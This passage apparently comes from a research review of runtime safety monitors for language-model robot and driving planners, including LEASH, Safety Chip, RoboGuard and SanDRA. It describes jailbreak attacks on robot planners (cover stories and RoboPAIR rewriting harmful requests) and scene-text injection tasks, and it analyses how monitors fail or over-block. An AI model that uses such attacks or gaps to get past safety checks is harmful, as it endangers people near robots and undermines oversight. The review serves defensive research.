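Cui and colleagues tested C-TRAIL in Highway-env, a simple traffic simulator, on a highway, a merging lane, a roundabout and an intersection. They also tested it on two datasets of German traffic recorded by drones, highD for motorways and rounD for roundabouts. Each run lasted ten one-second steps. They compared C-TRAIL with seven other planners. Three used no language model, one was a language model fine-tuned to predict trajectories, and three followed a language model's advice without a trust score.

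On average, C-TRAIL reduced the displacement error along the trajectory by 40.2% and the error at its end point by 51.7%. The success rate, which allows a tolerance of two metres, rose by 16.9 percentage points. On the simulated highway it was 88.3%, compared with 73.2% for DiLu, the strongest competitor. With more lanes and denser traffic than in training, C-TRAIL's success rate fell by 1.7 points on average and DiLu's by 8.4.

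Removing the trust weighting lowered the highway success rate to 72.4%. Filtering by trust score raised the share of correct relations from the language model from 63.4% to 86.1%, so about one in seven of the relations that reached the planner was still wrong. With the weighting in place, roughly one highway run in eight failed, and the paper has no separate measure for collisions.

To test how the trust score reacts to errors, the team replaced 40% of the relations with random wrong ones from the fourth step onwards. Trust fell from 0.87 to 0.43 by the tenth step. Random errors are easier for this method to detect because they tend to contradict each other, and the team did not test the same error in all five answers. In one of the paper's failure cases, the trust filter discarded an approaching vehicle, and the planner treated the lane as clear.

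C-TRAIL is also too slow. It is meant to produce a new plan every five to ten seconds, but a step took about 18 seconds, three quarters of it spent waiting for the language model. A car at 24 metres per second covers more than 400 metres in that time. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robot safety, warns that the time a monitor takes to diagnose a problem can lead to the collision it is meant to prevent. Cui and colleagues propose storing earlier answers or running a smaller model in the car, and they let the search continue without the language model's advice when its answer is late.

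The paper's conclusion reports that the trust mechanism detects errors "empirically", without claiming a guarantee, and adds that formal safety verification for planners with language models "remains an open challenge".

### RoboRisk and the three gates of LEASH

C-TRAIL scores the adviser's answers, while LEASH has a separate model check each action before the robot takes it. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) also introduces a benchmark named RoboRisk, because most earlier tests covered only harmful requests and several were limited to text. RoboRisk has 92 tasks in simulation and 13 on a physical robot arm. All run in a closed loop, in which the robot acts, observes the result and plans again.

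| Category | Simulated tasks | Physical tasks | Source of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-level refusal | 29 | 3 | The request itself is unsafe |
| Plan repair | 21 | 4 | The request is fine, but the obvious way to carry it out is not, as when a laptop lies under the path of a full cup |
| Execution-time hazard | 15 | 2 | Something changes during the motion, such as a cat jumping into the target basket |
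| Injection | 12 | 2 | Text in the scene tries to redirect the robot |
| Sequential memory | 15 | 2 | Earlier information, such as an allergy, makes a later request unsafe |

People reviewed every run and classified it as harm, safe success, or safe but incomplete. Harm includes situations that would probably have caused damage without intervention, such as moving a knife above a hand. For unsafe requests, safe success means refusing, and for sudden hazards it means stopping in time.

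LEASH adds three checks, called gates, and a written policy of 13 safety rules to an ordinary robot planner. Both the planner and the gates receive the policy. Each gate sends the camera images, the instruction and a short history to a learned model, which returns a safety score between 0 and 1.

- The task gate reviews the user's instruction before planning starts, and it can end the task.
- The action gate reviews every action or longer skill that the planner proposes. If it rejects one, the planner has to propose something else.
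- The commit gate interrupts a skill just before the gripper opens or the robot pours.

The task and action gates approve anything that scores above 0.5. The commit gate, which reviews operations that may be irreversible, has a threshold of 0.3, so it is the most permissive of the three. By default, the scores come from Jev, a "decision model" that picks from fixed answers with a probability and writes no text. Jev takes 1.5 to 2 seconds per review, while the general-purpose model GPT-6 Luna took about 12.

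### Harm and completed tasks, with and without the gates

The team tested six models released in September 2026, four of them in simulation and five on the robot. Each simulation result comes from 276 runs, three per task. On the robot, each planner attempted all 13 tasks once.

| Planner | Setting | Harm without LEASH | Harm with LEASH | Safe success without | Safe success with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
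| GPT-6 Astra | Simulation | 11.2% | 0% | 79.0% | 80.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Simulation | 18.5% | 1.4% | 72.1% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Simulation | 9.1% | 5.8% | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Simulation | 61.2% | 12.7% | 23.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Robot | 2 of 13 | 0 | 9 of 13 | 11 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Robot | 5 of 13 | 0 | 6 of 13 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Robot | 3 of 13 | 0 | 7 of 13 | 11 |
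| Gemini 4 Argon | Robot | 2 of 13 | 0 | 8 of 13 | 11 |
| Grok 4.7 | Robot | 10 of 13 | 5 | 3 of 13 | 7 |

Harm fell for every planner and safe success rose. For GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol in simulation, the average run took only 1.7% longer.

The overall success rate counts refusals as successes, so it doesn't show how much work is left unfinished. The effect is clearest on the plan-repair tasks, where the robot has to finish the job. Without LEASH, GPT-6 Astra caused harm in 20 of 63 such runs, succeeded in 36 and left 7 incomplete. With LEASH, it caused no harm, succeeded in 38 and left 25 incomplete. LEASH therefore mostly replaced harmful runs with incomplete ones. A better reviewer leaves fewer tasks unfinished. With the slower GPT-6 Luna in the gates, GPT-6 Astra completed 55 of the 63 runs and again caused no harm. On the memory tasks, GPT-6 Astra caused no harm even without LEASH,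 yet adding LEASH reduced its successes from 30 of 45 runs to 22.

Some of the caution is unrelated to LEASH. With or without the gates, none of the planners safely completed either of the two robot tasks that involved working near a person's hand. When the team replaced the mannequin's arm with a phone or a power strip, the same models started work at once.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the gates. The planners in the comparison runs did not receive the written policy, and Zhu and colleagues considered it too expensive to test the policy and the gates separately. Judging from their logs, the policy seems to account for most of the improvement. Jev's task gate blocked only about half of the unsafe goals, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol refused the rest themselves. With OpenAI's Decisions API in place of Jev, the gate blocked just 4 of 87 unsafe requests, but GPT-6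 Astra still caused no harm on those tasks.

The action gate looks far more accurate, but the two stronger GPT planners rarely propose anything dangerous. With these planners, at most 2 of the 846 to 2,288 labelled approvals per gate were unsafe, and a gate that approved everything might have scored almost as well. With GPT-6 Luna as the planner, the gates approved between 25 and 33 unsafe actions.

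Thirteen runs without harm are weak evidence, since a robot with a true harm rate of 20% would complete all thirteen without harm about 5% of the time. The 276 simulated runs support a tighter bound on the harm rate, but they are not independent, because they repeat 92 tasks that vary 19 basic ones. The results also depend on the choice of tasks. GPT-6 Astra caused harm in 11% of RoboRisk's simulated refusal runs without LEASH. *GPT-6 伤人实测曝光* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the same model attempted the harmful request in 97 of 100 trials of RoboHarm, a robot test consisting only of five openly harmful requests.

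### What a guarantee would need

Neither system has a formal specification. C-TRAIL maximises a reward, and LEASH's policy is written in English. Some of LEASH's rules would translate well into temporal logic. For example, the rule against carrying open liquids over objects that must stay dry could become G(carrying_liquid → ¬above(d)), with one copy for each such object d and a definition of "above" in coordinates. The rule to handle sharp objects with "appropriate orientation and placement" has no obvious translation. Without a statement of what is forbidden, it is easy to build a monitor that checks for the wrong thing. *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (2026) notes that existing monitors for models that turn instructions directly into robot movements predict whether the robot will fail at its task. They are not designed to flag a robot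 that carries out a forbidden task competently.

The next requirement is a sound check, one that never approves an action that violates the specification. C-TRAIL's agreement score is not sound, as the five wrong answers show. Ordinary code could replace it for relations between vehicles, because the correct relation follows from coordinates already in the prompt. Reachability checks, which engineers use in driving, should determine whether a manoeuvre can end in a collision. For the liquid rule, a program could compute the space that the cup passes through and compare it with the position of every listed object. The check would also have to cover the whole motion. LEASH's commit gate reviews only gripper opening and pouring, so other hazards that arise midway through a long skill go unchecked.

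A learned model will still make some judgements, such as whether water would damage an unfamiliar object. A guarantee then needs a bound on the model's errors, especially its miss rate, the share of unsafe proposals it approves. Miss rates can vary greatly with the kind of danger. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) found that guards that read only the instruction flagged nearly all bluntly harmful requests but few in which the harm was implied, although people recognised most of the implied harms.

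Multiplying the error rates of the planner and the gate is valid only if the gate is as reliable on the planner's own mistakes as on the cases used to test it. In that case, if one proposal in 100 is unsafe and the gate misses one unsafe proposal in 20, one proposal in 2,000 would be unsafe and get through. If the planner and the gate misjudge the same situations, the share could be close to one in 100.

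Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared Jev with language models at grading texts. On the answers where Jev was most confident and wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated its mistake. If their errors were independent, about 50% would have. The figure may differ for camera images, but the result shows that models with different designs can still make the same errors.

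Adding checkers helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Using models from different developers may not solve this, since in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. Engineers also cannot derive the missing bound from agreement between checkers, because *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows that such bounds fail when models share an error without contradicting each other.

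The miss rate therefore has to be measured on labelled cases, preferably unsafe proposals from the planner itself. Blocking all of 299 independent proposals of this kind would put the miss rate below 1% at 95% confidence, as with the warehouse robot's 299 clean runs. Some robots use calibrated confidence to decide when to ask for help, and this can give a bound even when the model makes mistakes. LEASH's logs lack the data needed for the action gate, because the robot never carried out the rejected actions and nobody labelled them. Collecting enough cases would also take a long time with a planner like GPT-6 Astra, which seldom proposes anything unsafe once it has the policy.

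## Safety rules translated into logic and checked during the task: Safety Chip and RoboGuard

LEASH's policy is a list of English rules, and a learned model judges whether each action obeys them. Once such rules are in temporal logic, a short conventional program can judge the actions instead, and its answers follow exactly from the formulas. Two robot systems, Safety Chip from 2023 and RoboGuard from 2025, work this way. Both use a language model to translate the rules, which is their weak point, because if the model mistranslates a rule, the program will strictly enforce the wrong formula.

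### One rule from English to enforcement

Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, add a rule checker to an existing language-model planner. A person states the rules in English. Take a hospital robot with the rule "never enter the lab before disinfecting". A language model first picks out the phrases that refer to places or objects, here "the lab", and a program matches each phrase to the most similar entry in a list of known objects. The program then replaces the phrase with a letter, and the language model translates the shortened sentence with the help of about twenty worked examples. With the lab back in its place, the result is:

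¬in_lab W disinfect

The proposition in_lab is true whenever the robot is in the lab, and disinfect is true at the instant the robot disinfects itself. W ("weak until") works like U, except that the second event need not happen, so a robot that stays out of the lab doesn't have to disinfect itself.

An expert in temporal logic then reads the formula and confirms or corrects it. Yang and colleagues cite a study in which even experts found it easier to check a formula than to write one. A program converts the confirmed formula into an automaton, a simple machine whose state changes according to what is true at each instant. This rule needs three states:

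| Current state | Robot disinfects | Robot is in the lab and is not disinfecting | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Cleared | Violated | Waiting |
| Cleared | Cleared | Cleared | Cleared |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

Suppose the user asks for a sample from the lab. The automaton starts in Waiting, and the planner proposes entering the lab. This would move the automaton to Violated, so the monitor blocks the action before the robot moves. The planner then proposes going to the disinfection station, which leaves the automaton in Waiting, and then disinfecting, which moves it to Cleared. The robot may now enter the lab, collect the sample and leave.

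When an action is blocked, a language model tends to propose much the same thing again unless its prompt changes. Safety Chip therefore sends the rules, the earlier actions and the changes in truth values to a language model, which explains what went wrong, and adds the explanation to the planner's prompt. A poor explanation can waste time, but it can't get a forbidden action approved, because the automaton has already rejected that action.

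Some rules require a later action, such as "if you open the fridge, close it later". The fridge may be open during the task but not at the end, so the monitor also checks whether the planner may declare the task finished. In one example from the paper, a robot delivering a book passes through a hallway, and a rule requires anyone who has been there to visit a statue later. The monitor prevents the robot from finishing until it has visited the statue. Safety Chip detects that the robot was in the hallway because it tracks what becomes true during a movement as well as at the end of it.

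Safety Chip joins all the rules with "and" before it builds the automaton, so the monitor can catch conflicts between them. Suppose a second rule forbids going to the statue. Either rule by itself would let the robot into the hallway, but nothing the robot does after entering can satisfy both, so the monitor stops it at the entrance. However, the automaton contains no floor plan. Under the first rule alone, the robot could still enter the hallway when the only door to the statue is locked, and then be unable to obey the rule. Shields prevent this by using a model of the surroundings.

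### What the checking achieved

Yang and colleagues tested Safety Chip on 20 tasks in VirtualHome, a household simulator, with one to five rules per task. They used GPT-4 for all the language work. One set of rules covered only the order of visits to four rooms, and the other also covered objects.

| Planner | Rooms: completed | Rooms: safe | Objects: completed | Objects: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
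| No rules given | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| Rules in the prompt | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Rules in the prompt, reworded by experts | 100% | 54% | 96% | 62% |
| Safety Chip, unchecked formulas | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Safety Chip, formulas checked by experts | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

The 100% safety rate in the last row follows from the test setup. A run counted as safe if it never violated the automaton, the simulator supplied exact truth values, and the monitor blocked every action that would have caused a violation, so a lower rate would have meant a bug. The row for unchecked formulas is more informative. Mistranslated rules lowered safety by 16 points in the room tests and 6 points in the object tests, and lowered completion by 22 and 10 points, respectively, because they let some forbidden actions through and blocked some harmless ones.

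The team also ran two tasks on Spot, a four-legged robot, with up to ten rules per task. Safety Chip again had a safety rate of 100% and completed 98% of runs. With more than five rules, a planner that had them only in its prompt never completed a run without breaking one, and a planner that wrote its plan as code followed them in 40% of runs. These were 2023 models, and current ones would probably follow ten written rules much better. The Spot tests also assumed correct translations and no mechanical failures.

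### RoboGuard: formulas for the map the robot has

An expert can check ten rules about known rooms in advance, but not rules about a building the robot has yet to explore. RoboGuard starts from general rules and writes new formulas as the robot's map grows. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) gave it three general rules: respect privacy, harm nobody, and avoid hazardous areas.

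The robot's map is a graph of regions and objects, with edges that show which regions connect and where the robot can reach each object from. A second language model, separate from the planner, receives the rules, the map and a list of the robot's commands. It reasons through each rule step by step and writes formulas about the commands. For example, if the map contains a region called construction_area_1, the rule about hazardous areas could become G(¬goto(construction_area_1)). This model doesn't receive the user's instructions, so they can't make it drop a rule, even if they manipulate the planner.

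The second stage converts the formulas into an automaton and runs the proposed plan through it. Ravichandran and colleagues describe this stage as control synthesis that follows the proposed plan as closely as safety permits, but their published algorithm is simpler. It returns the plan if the plan satisfies the formulas, and otherwise returns the safety formulas themselves. It doesn't search for the closest safe alternative, so if only the last step of a plan breaks a rule, the user doesn't automatically get the harmless steps before it.

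For the simulations, the team wrote ten versions of each of seven harmful requests, such as colliding with a person or blocking an exit, and tried all 70 in three kinds of environment. Some attacks wrapped the request in a fixed cover story. Others used RoboPAIR, a program that repeatedly rewrites a request until a robot's planner accepts it. Both the planner and the trusted model were GPT-4o.

| Request | Harmful plans executed without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
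|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Fixed cover story | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared in advance | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, sees RoboGuard's decisions | – | 2.5% |
| RoboPAIR, also sees the map | – | 2.9% |
| RoboPAIR, also sees the formulas | – | 3.8% |
| RoboPAIR, sees all of these | – | 5.2% |

Each check took one call to the trusted model and about 4,300 tokens. In the simulated office building, 4.3% of attacks succeeded with the reasoning step and 12.8% without it. When the team made the model's answers more random, the rate rose to 25.7% without reasoning but stayed at 4.3% with it.

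On a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner, the RoboPAIR attack succeeded in all 35 attempts without RoboGuard and in none with it. In one test, an attacker told the robot to find a person and drive into them. The map was empty at first, so RoboGuard wrote no formulas and let the robot explore. When a person appeared on the map, RoboGuard wrote a formula that kept the robot away from them. Although RoboGuard blocked all 35 attempts, the attack's true success rate could still be about 8%, and the attempts were variations on only seven requests.

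RoboGuard didn't stop the robot from completing any of the safe tasks, in simulation or on the Jackal. But most of these tasks, such as counting chairs or checking whether a door was closed, involved nothing close to what the rules prohibited, so they would rarely reveal a formula that forbids too much.

### What the theorem covers

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the output of the second stage satisfies the safety formulas, whatever plan the language model proposes. The proof is short because the algorithm outputs a plan only if the automaton accepts it. A harmful plan can therefore pass only if a formula is wrong or missing, and the team traced RoboGuard's failures to such errors. Some of the rules involved complicated timing, and others depended on subtle facts about objects, for example that a hammer is a tool but can also serve as a weapon.

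The attack figures probably understate how often the formulas are incomplete. A missing rule about hammers causes no harm in a run where nobody asks for a weapon, so it doesn't show up in the results.

The theorem also assumes that the map is correct. If the detector misses a person, the trusted model lacks the information to write a formula about them. Ravichandran and colleagues list this as a limitation and leave protection of the perception system to other methods.

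Even with a correct map and a sensible formula, RoboGuard can approve a plan that takes the robot through a forbidden region. Its formulas refer to commands such as goto(region_2), not to the route that the command chooses. A plan with the single step goto(region_2) therefore satisfies G(¬goto(region_1)) even if the shortest route leads through region_1. The command for inspecting an object also drives the robot to the region beside it, so the trusted model has to ban that command separately. Safety Chip avoids this problem if the system can predict the route, because its propositions describe where the robot is.

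### Well-formed formulas that mean the wrong thing

A syntax checker catches a missing bracket, but it can't tell whether a formula matches the user's intention. Here are four grammatical translations of "never enter the lab before disinfecting", with their verdicts on three runs:

| Formula | Disinfects, then enters | Enters, then disinfects on the way out | Does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬in_lab W disinfect | allowed | forbidden | allowed |
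| ¬in_lab U disinfect | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| G(in_lab → F disinfect) | forbidden | allowed | allowed |
| ¬disinfect W in_lab | forbidden | allowed | allowed |

The second formula requires every robot to disinfect, including one that only delivers mail. The third requires disinfection at some point after each visit. The last reverses the order, so a monitor enforcing it would stop the robot from disinfecting until it had contaminated the lab.

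This last mistake occurs in the Safety Chip paper's own translation prompt. One worked example pairs the rule "you can't go to B if you haven't picked up A" with a formula that means the robot must not pick up A until it is at B. If A is a mask and B is an infectious ward, the robot may enter without the mask but may not pick up the mask before entering. The next example in the prompt translates the same kind of rule in the right order.

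Even the first formula may not be what the hospital wants, because once the robot has disinfected, it can re-enter the lab all day without doing so again. A rule for every visit would be (¬in_lab W disinfect) ∧ G(leaves_lab → (¬in_lab W disinfect)), where leaves_lab is true at the first instant the robot is outside the lab. The English sentence is ambiguous between the two versions, so even a better translator would have to ask which one is right.

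Dantas and colleagues call such translation the bottleneck of the whole field and report that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL were semantically correct on one benchmark. The figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4o scored the lower figure without special training, and Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, scored the higher one after training on the benchmark's own kind of problem. The team also tested o1-mini and two smaller Gemma 2 models.

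Planetarium contains 145,918 pairs of an English description and a correct PDDL problem. They cover three standard puzzles, in which a robot stacks blocks, carries balls between rooms or paints floor tiles. The same problem can be written in different ways, so the benchmark turns the model's version and the correct one into graphs, adds the facts that the goal implies, and tests whether the graphs match. A planner could find a plan for 94.4% of GPT-4o's problems, but about three quarters of those did not match the description.

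The figures are weaker evidence about safety rules than the survey's use of them suggests. Planetarium tests descriptions of a starting situation and a goal, not translations of prohibitions into temporal logic. Many of the errors also had little to do with meaning. The models repeatedly declared object types that the puzzles don't use, probably because published versions of the same puzzles often include them. Accuracy rose sharply when Zuo and colleagues ignored this mistake.

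The models are also two years old. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) reports high correctness from current models on goals for video-game tests, although some still made syntax errors or produced plausible but wrong translations. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-5 translated plans and rules for a model checker. The resulting verdicts on whether plans met their specifications had an F1 score (which combines misses and false alarms) of 96.3%, but nobody verified that the translations were faithful. For temporal logic, the survey found no study with a semantic error rate below 10% on open-ended tasks.

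Small error rates add up when a robot has many rules. If a model translates each rule correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all ten rules in a set of ten right only 60% of the time. At 99% per rule, it gets all ten right 90% of the time.

### Catching a wrong formula

Human confirmation has the best evidence, since it raised Safety Chip's safety rate from 84% to 100% in the room tests. But it requires someone who can read temporal logic, and most hospitals don't employ anyone who can. It also suits fixed rules better than RoboGuard's, which can change whenever the robot detects something new. Some tools, such as NL2Spec, instead prompt the user to clarify ambiguous requirements, though Dantas and colleagues report that errors persist when requirements are new or unclear.

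With back-translation, the user can check a formula without reading logic. A program or a second model turns the formula back into English, and the user compares the result with the original rule. The reversed formula would become "do not disinfect until you have entered the lab", which anyone would notice. But the versions with W and U could both become "do not enter the lab until you have disinfected", and the user would approve either. If a language model does the back-translation, it may also repeat the first model's mistake and produce a sentence that looks correct. Short example runs, like the columns of the table above, would reveal both problems, because the user only has to say which runs should be allowed.

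Fixed templates reduce the number of possible mistakes. In NL2LTL, a software package that the survey covers, experts wrote the formulas for a set of standard patterns beforehand, so the language model only chooses a pattern for each instruction and fills in the blanks. All the rules in the VirtualHome tests fit two families of patterns, one for things to avoid and one for events that trigger a duty, so a modest set of templates may cover much of what households need. The model can still put the mask and the ward in the wrong blanks. A form with the fields "the robot may enter" and "only after it has" would let a person fill in the blanks directly, without a model to translate the rule.

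Templates could also help RoboGuard. If it applied the pattern G(¬goto(r)) to every hazardous region r, the trusted model would no longer have to write logic. The model would still have to decide which regions are hazardous, and no proof covers that decision.

### Monitors that warn and monitors that learn

Some monitors based on temporal logic predict violations instead of enforcing their rules. One is *ProbGuard* (2025), by Wang, Poskitt and colleagues. It records earlier runs and counts how often the agent moves from one situation to another, such as from "stove on, agent in kitchen" to "stove on, agent elsewhere". It uses these counts to estimate the probability that the current run will stay safe, and intervenes if the estimate falls below a threshold. Dantas and colleagues call runtime monitoring the most mature way to keep agents within their rules, and the best-known figure they cite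 is ProbGuard's 65.37% reduction in unsafe behaviour among household agents.

In the household tests, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, adding a warning to the prompt reduced unsafe behaviour from 40.63% to 14.07%. Some unsafe behaviour remained because the agent could ignore the warning. When the monitor stopped the agent instead, unsafe behaviour fell to 2.60%, but completed tasks fell from 59.38% to 10.42%.

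In principle, ProbGuard can provide a statistical guarantee that its estimate is within 0.1 of the true probability, at 95% confidence. For the household agents, this guarantee would require between 530 and 100,000 recorded runs per task, and the team used 30. It also assumes that the agent's next move depends only on its current situation as the monitor represents it, which may be false for a language model whose output depends on the whole conversation.

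The same paper reports warnings up to 38.66 seconds before a traffic violation, in tests on a driving system with no language model. At the threshold that gave the 38.66-second warning, the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe run. At the threshold with no false alarms, the earliest warning came 15.84 seconds before the violation, and the warning for one collision came only a third of a second before it.

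*LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025) uses temporal logic mainly to make an agent more competent. One language model acts, while another reads the completed runs and writes rules against the mistakes it finds. Under a typical rule, an agent that already has a wooden pickaxe must not craft another. An automaton then blocks actions that break these rules. On 100 simulated household tasks, completion rose from 47% to 72%. In Minecraft, the share of failed actions fell from 23% to 4.5%.

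The household comparison is somewhat biased towards LogicGuard, because its critic worked on the failed tasks for up to two further rounds, and part of the gain may come from trying again. The rules also don't guarantee safety. If the agent runs into the same rule too often, LogicGuard deletes it on the assumption that it is probably too strict. This is sensible for rules about pickaxes, but in the hospital a planner could get into the lab by trying repeatedly. Gokhale and colleagues allow for fixed safety rules written by experts, but their experiments used only learned rules.

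### Hazards without a predicate

A formula can use only the system's predicates, which are basic statements that a program can evaluate as true or false. Safety Chip has seven, covering whether the robot is at a place, whether an object is switched on, open, grabbed or touched, and whether one object is on or in another. None of them describes disinfecting. The predicate is_touched(dispenser) comes closest, but it would also be true if the robot bumped into an empty dispenser.

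The rule G(¬is_on(can, hotplate)) is valid and keeps the can of solvent off the hotplate, but it also stops the robot from heating a can of soup. A better rule would mention what the can contains, but Safety Chip has no predicate for that, so designers have to write the rule in terms of positions. Translation can't solve this problem, because a formula about positions can't distinguish soup from solvent, whatever logical operators it uses.

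Missing predicates were also the most common reason for LogicGuard's failures in the household tests. Its program generates predicates automatically from the objects it detects and treats every object as separate. A formula requiring each of four boxes to hold one of four plates therefore has to list all 24 arrangements. In Minecraft, where people chose the predicates, the rules were simpler and more reliable.

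Designers can add a predicate such as contains_solvent(can), but the system then needs a way to determine whether it is true. In a simulator, the program can look up the answer. A real robot usually needs a learned detector, which Yang and colleagues leave to future work.

Motion is even harder to handle because danger often depends on continuous quantities. The distance that counts as "too close to the car ahead" varies, since a 20-metre gap is ample in a car park but dangerous on a motorway. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that their logic may be unsuitable where a system's dynamics matter for safety. A formula can include the predicate too_close, but to evaluate it, a program has to calculate where both cars could be over the next few seconds.

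## Reachable sets and fail-safe trajectories for driving: SanDRA

SanDRA, a driving planner from the Technical University of Munich, checks every manoeuvre that a language model proposes. A conventional program calculates where the car could be while carrying out the manoeuvre, and rejects the proposal if other vehicles leave no room for it. Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SANDRA*, call the accepted actions "provably safe". That claim depends mainly on an escape manoeuvre that the car must always keep ready, but the team's driving simulations included only a crude substitute for it.

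### From a described scene to a formula

At each decision, a program uses template sentences to describe the road type, the weather, the car's own speed and steering angle, and the position, speed and acceleration of nearby vehicles. A passenger can add a wish such as "drive faster". The language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, returns three manoeuvres ranked from best to worst. Each manoeuvre combines a speed action with a lane action.

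Unlike Safety Chip and RoboGuard, SanDRA doesn't need a language model to write logic, because people wrote a formula for every action in advance. In the formulas, a is the car's acceleration in m/s².

| Action | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | G(−0.2 ≤ a ≤ 0.2) | Acceleration always stays close to zero |
| Accelerate | G(a > 0.2) | The car always speeds up |
| Decelerate | G(a < −0.2) | The car always slows down |
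| Stop | FG standstill | The car is standing still at the end |
| Follow lane | G in_lane(current) | The car is always in its present lane |
| Change left or right | FG in_lane(neighbour) | The car is in the neighbouring lane at the end |

On a finite run, FG and GF require only that the statement be true at the last instant. The pair "accelerate, follow lane" becomes G(a > 0.2) ∧ G in_lane(current).

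Four speed actions and three lane actions make twelve pairs. This small vocabulary rules out translation errors, but it also prevents the model from proposing unusual maneuvers, such as pulling half onto the verge to let an ambulance through. The predicates are also less strict than they sound. For example, in_lane is true if any part of the car overlaps the lane, so a car straddling the line counts as being in both lanes.

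SanDRA then combines the manoeuvre's formula with formalised traffic rules using a logical "and". *No More Traffic Tickets* (2025), a tutorial on making automated vehicles comply with traffic law, covers this kind of formalisation. Lin and colleagues used three German rules, which require a safe distance, forbid abrupt braking without a reason, and set the speed limit.

The German regulations give no distance in metres. They require enough room to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. SanDRA calculates this as

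d = v² / (2b) − w² / (2c) + v · t

Here v is the car's speed and b is its maximum deceleration, so the first term is its braking distance. The vehicle ahead has speed w and maximum deceleration c, and the formula subtracts that vehicle's braking distance. The last term is the distance the car travels during the reaction time t, before it brakes.

Lin and colleagues set b to 6 m/s², c to 12 m/s² and t to 0.4 seconds. For two cars that both travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), this gives

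d = 400/12 − 400/24 + 20 · 0.4 = 33⅓ − 16⅔ + 8 = 24⅔ metres

If both cars could brake equally hard, 8 metres would be enough. The remaining two thirds of the distance comes from assuming that the car ahead brakes twice as hard, which is harder than ordinary cars can brake. The formula gives 1.6 metres at 3 metres per second in a car park, and 49.5 metres at 30 metres per second on a motorway. The predicate keeps_safe_distance compares the actual gap with the formula's result at every time step.

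### Where each car could be

Engineers used reachable sets in driving long before language models. In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (2014), Althoff and Dolan tested the approach on an automated vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. SanDRA extends this approach by computing a separate reachable set for each manoeuvre that the language model proposes.

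A car is travelling at 20 metres per second and can brake or accelerate by up to 6 m/s². After 1.6 seconds, its front bumper could be anywhere from 24.3 to 39.7 metres further along the road. The manoeuvre "accelerate" narrows this range to 32.3 to 39.7 metres, and "decelerate" narrows it to 24.3 to 31.7 metres. The program then removes every position that would overlap another vehicle. If no positions are left at some time step, the car cannot carry out the manoeuvre without a collision, and SanDRA rejects it. C-TRAIL's feasibility score did not include such a test.

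The result depends on how the program predicts the motion of other vehicles. A most-likely prediction gives each vehicle a single future path, such as continuing straight at its current speed. A set-based prediction covers every position the vehicle could reach within assumed limits on its acceleration and speed. The prediction also excludes some illegal behaviour, such as reversing in a lane or changing into a lane for oncoming traffic, to keep this region manageable. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) shows how to remove the rule-breaking part of a reachable set so that the remainder still encloses all legal behaviour.

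Suppose another car is 10 metres ahead in the same lane, also at 20 metres per second, with no other lane available. After 1.6 seconds, the two predictions leave different amounts of room:

| Prediction | Rear of the car ahead | Room to accelerate | Room to decelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely (constant speed) | at 42 m | 32.3 to 39.7 m | 24.3 to 31.7 m |
| Set-based (may brake at 12 m/s²) | possibly already at 26.6 m | none | 24.3 to 26.6 m |

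With the most-likely prediction, the program would let the car accelerate towards a vehicle that may be about to brake. Set-based prediction prevents this, but over a long horizon its regions can block the whole road, just as the walking person's possible positions soon filled the warehouse. In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff therefore plan far ahead with the most-likely prediction and use set-based prediction only over a short horizon. SanDRA can also combine the two, using set-based prediction to check for collisions and most-likely prediction to check traffic rules.

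### An intersection where the first two proposals fail

Lin and colleagues illustrate the method with a street scene from a German town. The car is approaching traffic lights at 7.7 metres per second and already slowing down. There is another lane to its right, and the user has asked it to drive faster. GPT-4o ranks three pairs:

1. accelerate and change to the right lane
2. keep speed and change to the right lane
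3. decelerate and follow the lane

The program covers the next 2.5 seconds in 0.1-second steps. If the car accelerates into the right lane, the reachable set almost vanishes by step 23 and is empty at step 24, because the vehicle in front is predicted to fill all the remaining space. The set also becomes empty if the car keeps its speed in the right lane. If the car slows down in its present lane, the set is not empty at any step, and a motion planner finds a trajectory inside it. Searching only within the set also makes the planner faster.

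Slowing down is still acceptable under set-based prediction, which allows for less convenient behavior by the other vehicles. However, the reachable set becomes empty once the program adds the traffic rules. The distance rule requires the car to be able to avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead stops suddenly, and the car is going too fast to meet it without braking abruptly, which another rule forbids. With no acceptable proposal left, SanDRA switches to a fail-safe trajectory and brings the car to a standstill, although the user had asked it to drive faster.

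### Why room on the road is not yet a proof

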